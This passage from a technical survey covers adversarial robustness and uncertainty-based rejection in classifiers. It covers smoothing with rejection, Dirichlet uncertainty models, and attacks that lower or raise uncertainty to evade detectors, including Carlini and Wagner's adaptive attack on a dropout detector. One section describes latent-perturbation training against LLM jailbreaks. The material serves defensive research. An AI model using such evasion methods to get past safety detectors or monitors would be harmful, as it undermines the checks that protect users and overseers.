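Däubener and colleagues combined smoothing with rejection. Their system labels each noisy copy of an input with either a class or "uncertain". It guarantees that the answer stays the same and confident within one radius. Within a second radius, the answer either stays the same or becomes a rejection, so an attacker cannot cause a confident change of class.

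Suppose 80% of the noisy copies of a cat image yield a confident "cat", 5% a confident "dog" and 15% "uncertain". If the system could not reject, a third of the uncertain copies would count as "cat" and the rest as "dog". Applying the formula for $R$ to the relevant shares, with $\sigma = 0.25$, gives:

| Guarantee | Shares compared | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays "cat", with no option to reject | 85% and 15% | 0.26 |
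| Answer stays "cat" and confident | 80% and 15% | 0.23 |
| Answer is "cat" or a rejection | 80% and 5% | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, Däubener and colleagues found that letting a classifier reject inputs increased by up to 20.93% the radius within which it does not confidently change class. This required no retraining.

In this example, uncertainty on noise could be useful if it were limited to the copies the network would otherwise call "dog", because the last radius would then grow. But training the network towards equal probabilities on every noisy copy would also turn the 80% of correct votes into "uncertain", and the system would then reject the clean image.

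### Noise and unfamiliar images

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) compares random noise with adversarial examples as training data for four models that predict Dirichlet distributions. PriorNet is Malinin and Gales's Prior Network, which also trains on outliers. EvNet predicts evidence for each class, DDNet learns from the predictions of an ensemble, and PostNet estimates how often inputs like the current one appeared in its training data.

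Kopetzki and colleagues trained each model in four ways: normally, with attacks on the predicted label, with attacks on the uncertainty estimate, and with random noise. They then used randomized smoothing to certify whether the model could tell familiar CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar SVHN house numbers. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of familiar images, then of unfamiliar ones, that the model identified correctly with a certificate at $\sigma = 0.5$:

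| Training | PriorNet | PostNet | DDNet | EvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 53.0 / 77.6 | 13.1 / 94.3 |
| Label attacks | 31.1 / 60.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 2.4 / 100.0 |
| Uncertainty attacks | 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 1.0 / 99.8 |
| Random noise | 89.3 / 38.7 | 65.3 / 73.2 | 80.5 / 45.1 | 63.9 / 85.6 |

A model that labels every input unfamiliar scores 0 on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones, for an average of 50. Most of the attack-trained models averaged little better than that. With noise training, the averages ranged from 63 to 75, although DDNet scored slightly higher with ordinary training.

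PriorNet was unstable even with noise. It certified only 1.5% of familiar images at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.8% at 0.2, but 89.3% at 0.5. None of the models did equally well on both kinds of image at any noise level.

The test probably favours noise training, because smoothing adds Gaussian noise to every image. A model that never saw noisy CIFAR-10 images in training may classify an image as unfamiliar because of the noise. Wrong answers can also receive certificates. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise-trained PostNet wrongly identified 32.3% of images with a certificate, and Kopetzki and colleagues consider such cases worse than adversarial examples.

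In the later conference version, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) report that adversarial training had only a minor effect on robustness, while median smoothing increased it significantly. Median smoothing takes the median of a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, so it too applies noise at test time.

### Perturbing the activations of language models

Researchers also choose between random and adversarial perturbations when they work with language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could a pixel value. Researchers instead perturb the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) cites evidence that language models can be very sensitive to such changes.

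Latent adversarial training searches for the most harmful perturbation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers out of a model. PGD takes 16 steps to find a perturbation with an L2 norm below 6 that makes a harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely. Training then adjusts the weights to favour the harmless answer despite the perturbation.

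*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't require searching for adversarial perturbations. It adds a normalized random perturbation to a vulnerable layer and trains the model for only 20 steps to give its original response. The paper's attack uses the same kind of random perturbation, so the training noise matches the attack, whereas random noise does not match FGSM or PGD attacks on images.

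The two methods use different losses, layers and training data, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the search. To isolate it, researchers would have to train one copy of a model with random perturbations and another with adversarial perturbations of equal size, then attack both with a search. The copy trained with random perturbations would probably do worse, as it does on images, because layers, like images, can have thousands of dimensions.

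## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty itself

When a system rejects uncertain inputs, an attacker can manipulate the uncertainty as well as the prediction. Keeping the uncertainty low is often easy, because many standard attacks lower it as a side effect, and an attacker who knows the uncertainty score can usually optimize it with gradients.

### How attacks lower entropy

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, attribute the side effect to class probabilities adding up to one. An attack that raises the probability of one wrong class lowers the total for the others, and once that class dominates, raising it further lowers the entropy. Suppose a network gives an image 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog", and the attack aims for "dog". The entropy starts at 0.20, rises to 0.69 at the decision boundary, and falls to 0.06 when "dog" reaches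 99%. An entropy threshold of 0.5 would catch an attack that stops near the boundary, as DeepFool does, but not one that continues to 99%.

Mutual information, which measures disagreement among several networks, has the same weakness. It equals the entropy of their averaged prediction minus their average entropy, so it can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. Two networks that are certain of different classes have a mutual information of 0.69. If an attack makes the averaged prediction 99% "dog" and 1% "cat", the mutual information is at most 0.06. Smith and Gal still see an advantage in mutual information, because entropy is also high on harmless ambiguous images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

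Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) measured these effects in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, using ensembles of ten networks, a common approximation to a Bayesian neural network. They attacked one member at radius 8/255 and kept only the attacks that turned a right answer into a wrong one. FGSM raised that member's entropy. PGD lowered it below the entropy on clean images, so detecting attacks by high entropy in that member worked worse than guessing. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction rose slightly under PGD, probably because the attack had not fooled all the other members.

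No single measure was best against both attacks. The total entropy of the ensemble worked well against FGSM, while measures of disagreement did best against PGD. In the PGD test, a detector could also have caught attacks by looking for unusually low entropy in the attacked member, but Schweighofer and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade this detector by keeping the entropy close to its original value.

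They did not attack the whole ensemble, but expected similar results because adversarial examples transfer between networks. Smith and Gal's bound suggests that the results could be much worse for the defender, because an attack that made the ensemble's average prediction confident in a wrong class would lower that prediction's entropy and remove the disagreement among the networks.

### Models that predict their own uncertainty

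Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether their four Dirichlet models, without adversarial training, could distinguish attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The attacks were designed only to change the predicted class. The uncertainty score was differential entropy, which is highest when the model assigns equal likelihood to every possible list of class probabilities.

They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged images that really are attacked, and recall is the share of attacked images that the detector flags. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing scores about 50. The lowest possible score is $100(1 - \ln 2) \approx 30.7$, which a model gets if it is more certain about every attacked image than about any clean one. The radii below are L2 distances on rescaled images:

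| Model | PGD, 0.2 | PGD, 0.5 | PGD, 1.0 | PGD, 2.0 | FGSM, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 66.9 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 65.4 |
| PriorNet | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 42.2 | 68.5 |
| DDNet | 60.5 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 32.3 | 69.7 |
| EvNet | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 65.7 |

Larger PGD attacks were generally harder to detect, even though they changed the images more. At radius 2.0, PostNet and DDNet scored within two points of the minimum, so they were more certain about almost all attacked images than about clean ones. FGSM attacks were easier to detect, as they were for the ensembles.

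Using mutual information as the measure raised PostNet's score under PGD at radius 2.0 from 31.6 to 76.3, but hardly changed the other three models' scores. PostNet's higher score is weak evidence of security because the attack was not designed to lower mutual information.

Uncertainty also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. At radius 0.5, PostNet classified 13.2% of the attacked images correctly. When Kopetzki and colleagues used its certainty to pick them out, the AUC-PR was 7.8. Random ranking would score about 13.2, and the lowest possible score is about 6.9. PostNet was therefore usually less certain when it was right than when it was wrong, so a stricter certainty threshold would mostly have rejected correct answers first.

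### Changing what looks familiar

Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty directly, ignoring the predicted class. One attack raised the uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images so that they looked foreign to the model. The other lowered it on SVHN house numbers, which the models had not trained on, so that they looked familiar. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two datasets apart, with attacks at radius 0.5:

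| Model | No attack | CIFAR-10 images attacked | SVHN images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.870 | 0.302 | 0.335 |
| PriorNet | 0.624 | 0.138 | 0.148 |
| DDNet | 0.870 | 0.293 | 0.262 |
| EvNet | 0.880 | 0.246 | 0.479 |

Every attacked score is below 0.5, so a house number was more likely to look familiar than a CIFAR-10 image was.

An attacker can do harm by raising a model's uncertainty as well as by lowering it. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give the example of a hospital system that uses uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the uncertainty could make the hospital carry out many unnecessary tests.

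They also describe an earlier attack that raises the confidence of wrong answers and lowers the confidence of right ones without changing any predictions. Accuracy without rejection stays the same, so a user who looks only at the predicted classes would not notice the attack, but the system then rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones.

### A detector based on dropout

A detector can catch most standard attacks and still fail against one designed for it. The clearest example among the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. The detector classifies each image several times, 30 in their tests, with a different random part switched off each time. If $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $L$ runs, the uncertainty is

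$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \|p_i\|_2^2 - \|\bar p\|_2^2$$

This is the variance of the predictions, summed over the classes. It is 0 when all runs give the same prediction. On MNIST, the detector rejected images with $U$ above 0.02. If 29 runs give a 3 probability 1 and one run gives an 8 probability 1, $U$ is 0.064, so one differing run can be enough for a rejection. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. The detector therefore measures something close to the disagreement within an ensemble.

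The detector did well at first, catching 96% of the MNIST adversarial examples made with FGSM and another older attack, with a false alarm rate below 1%. When Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger attack without adapting it to the detector, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Their first adaptive attack treated "rejected" as an extra class to avoid, with a score that depended on $U$. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, because the size of $U$ varied too widely for the attack to balance it against the size of the perturbation. $U$ varied this much because it depends on probabilities rather than raw scores. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show that the defence partly withstood an informed attacker.

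The second adaptive attack left $U$ out altogether. Carlini and Wagner sampled $K$ versions of the network, each with a different fixed part switched off, and looked for a small perturbation that made all of them choose the same wrong class $t$. With $Z_j(x')_i$ as the score of class $i$ in version $j$, the loss was

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

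If every version predicts $t$, further random versions are likely to predict it too, so the variance is low even though the attack never computes it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The defence did force attackers to use larger perturbations. Their mean L2 length rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people could begin to notice the change, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where it was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner regard dropout as the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break, and they see randomization as the most promising direction for future work. Detectors that relied on a second neural network did much worse, since evading them on MNIST required perturbations only about 10% longer.

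The same loss, with one term for each member, would suit an attack on an ensemble trained to disagree on noise. A member's term stops falling once its score for $t$ exceeds its next-highest score by the margin $\kappa$, so a single network with very large scores can't outweigh the others. Bagnall and colleagues' attack added up the members' raw scores, so it lacked this safeguard.

MNIST can also make a detector look better than it is. One of the ten methods worked there because the borders of real digit images are almost always black, while the attacks changed the border pixels slightly. That difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another method measured how typical an image's internal features were for its predicted class, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical than the originals.

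### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* gives a general reason to doubt large gains from detection. It proves that anyone with a robust detector at one radius can in principle build a robust classifier at half that radius.

Let $f$ be a model that either names a class or rejects the input. Call an image protected at radius $\varepsilon$ if $f$ accepts the clean image with the right answer and never accepts a wrong answer within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The new classifier $g$ has no reject option and handles an input $x'$ as follows:

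1. Run $f$ on $x'$. If $f$ accepts it, output that class.
2. If $f$ rejects it, search all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that $f$ accepts.
3. Output the class that $f$ gives this point. If there is no such point, output any class.

Suppose an attacker moves a protected image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $x'$. If $f$ accepts $x'$, its answer is right, because $f$ accepts no wrong answers within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $x'$, the search is sure to find a point that $f$ accepts, since $x$ is such a point and lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$. Any point the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x'$ and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$, so its class is also right. So $g$ correctly classifies every protected image under any attack of size at most $\varepsilon/2$.

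The classifier $g$ is too slow to use, because it may have to search a ball in thousands of dimensions for every input, but it shows what a claim about detection implies. Suppose a noise-trained network protected 80% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 16/255. Then $g$ would have a robust accuracy of at least 80% at 8/255, compared with 75.28% for the most robust network in Bunzel's collection. Training without adversarial examples would have beaten years of work on adversarial training. This is possible, but a weak attack in the evaluation would be a more likely explanation for the 80% figure.

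Protection covers every point in the ball, so a low error rate under one attack is not enough to show it. For example, the 2017 ensemble had a near-perfect result against FGSM, but multi-step attacks caused many undetected errors at the same radius, so the FGSM result implies nothing about $g$.

A similar construction turns a robust classifier into a detector. Given a classifier that is robust at radius $\varepsilon/2$, a slow detector can reject any input that has a differently classified point within $\varepsilon/2$. Clean images on which the classifier is robust pass this test. Suppose an attacker moves one of these images by up to $\varepsilon$ and gets a wrong answer. The midpoint between the original and attacked images is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier still labels it correctly and the detector rejects the attacked image.

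Noise training could be useful despite the theorem. Because the theorem halves the radius, a detector may protect more images than the best classifier does at the same radius. The theorem also sets no lower limit on the computation needed for training, so noise training could in principle match the robustness of existing methods with less computation. It doesn't rule out a fast detector in cases where every robust classifier is slow. A detector that stops only attackers who don't know about it may also be worth having, though it protects no images in the sense of the theorem.

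### The case for ordinary adversarial training

Ledda and colleagues argue that a special defence against uncertainty attacks may be unnecessary, because adversarial training already makes uncertainty harder to manipulate. They measure this by the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce inside the norm ball:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big) \;-\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

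A small span limits every attack on the entropy, whether it aims to raise or lower it.

Their theory covers two classes. Entropy is then highest at the decision boundary, so a network that keeps attacked images away from the boundary also limits how uncertain an attacker can make it. For attacks that lower entropy, they argue that adversarially trained networks are less confident to begin with. If images that look like $x$ belong to class A with probability $z$, ordinary training ideally predicts $z$. If an attack can shift the prediction by $\beta$ in either direction, adversarial training instead leads to

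$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the network predicts class A with 66% probability instead of 90%, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.64. An attacker who wants very low entropy must therefore reduce it by more.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. With a shift of 0.3, the attacker can raise the confidence from 66% to 96%, above the ordinary network's confidence on the clean image. This holds for any $\beta$ above 0, because $\alpha + \beta = z + 2\beta(1-z)$, which is greater than $z$ unless $z$ is 1. The theorem compares the two networks' entropies on clean images and doesn't show that attacks can lower entropy less in the more uncertain network. Higher entropy also gives no direct advantage once the operator adjusts the threshold to accept that network's less confident answers on clean images.

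Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They attacked 8,000 images from each dataset with 150 PGD steps, at radius 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. In two other tests, they mixed 800 outliers into the 8,000 ordinary images and lowered the entropy of the outliers. The outliers were handwritten digits in one test and photographs from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes in the other. The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes uncertainty estimates more secure under common attacks, with no extra defence.

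Kopetzki and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training did not help any of their models detect attacks. The two findings may be compatible, because adversarial training barely improved these models' robustness, and the RobustBench networks are much more robust. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, PostNet's accuracy under PGD was 13.2% with ordinary training and 12.8% with adversarial training, while DDNet's rose from 20.5% to 23.6%.

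A small uncertainty span still doesn't guarantee a useful reject option. The attack that Ledda and colleagues use to lower entropy makes the network more confident in the class it already predicts, which is usually the right one. To cause an undetected error on such an image, an attacker has to change the class as well. If the entropy hardly varies, right and wrong answers may have similar entropies. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, adding a confidence threshold removed almost none of an adversarially trained network's errors on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

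### A fair test of noise-trained uncertainty

To find out what random noise contributes, researchers would have to train several copies of the same network that differ only in how they perturb part of each batch. Every copy would use the same uncertainty target on that part:

| Perturbation in training | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| None | The effect of the uncertainty loss on its own |
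| Small uniform noise | What noise adds |
| One gradient step from a random start | What one extra gradient pass adds |
| PGD, 10 steps | What a longer search adds |

With a uniform target, the version without a perturbation amounts to label smoothing. An ordinary network and one with standard adversarial training would also be useful baselines. The weight $\lambda$ should be tuned separately for each version, because a value that suits noise might be far too large for PGD examples. PGD takes several times as much computation as noise, so the versions should be compared both at equal numbers of epochs and at equal computation.

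Each network would get its own threshold, chosen on clean validation images before any attack. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. The test should also include images with harmless noise. Testing on fresh noise from the training distribution would show whether the network has learned its training task.

Like CCAT's attack, the main attack should maximize confidence in a single wrong class. This works against entropy thresholds as well as confidence thresholds, because with ten classes, a confidence of 95% means the entropy is at most 0.31. To search thoroughly, the attacker can target each of the nine wrong classes separately and keep the most confident result. If the detector uses a different score, such as mutual information or a sum of ranks, another attack should look for wrong answers with a low value of that score. For an ensemble, the capped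 loss from the dropout attack would be a good start.

Restarts matter because a network may make confident errors in only a few small regions. If each random start has a 5% chance of finding one, 50 independent runs will find at least one 92% of the time. Some runs should start at the clean image and others at random points. The searches should extend to 1,000 steps or more, since CCAT's error rate kept rising with longer searches. Gradient-free attacks and examples transferred from the other trained copies would help reveal misleading gradients.

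Researchers should report the worst case for each image, not an average over attacks. Suppose three attacks each cause undetected errors on 20 of 100 images. The average is 20%, but if the attacks succeed on different images, an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 60. An image should therefore count as an error if any attempt produces a wrong answer that the system accepts. These errors should be reported as a share of all images, so that rejecting many inputs can't hide them. Researchers should also report how many clean images an attacker can make the system reject.

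If the attacks are strong enough, doubling the number of steps or restarts should barely change the result, and the error rate should approach 100% as the radius grows. An attacker with no limit on the radius can replace a cat with an ordinary photograph of a truck that the system accepts, so if the error rate stays low at very large radii, the attack is failing. The experiment should use at least one dataset harder than MNIST and several random seeds, since single-step training can collapse in some runs and not in others.
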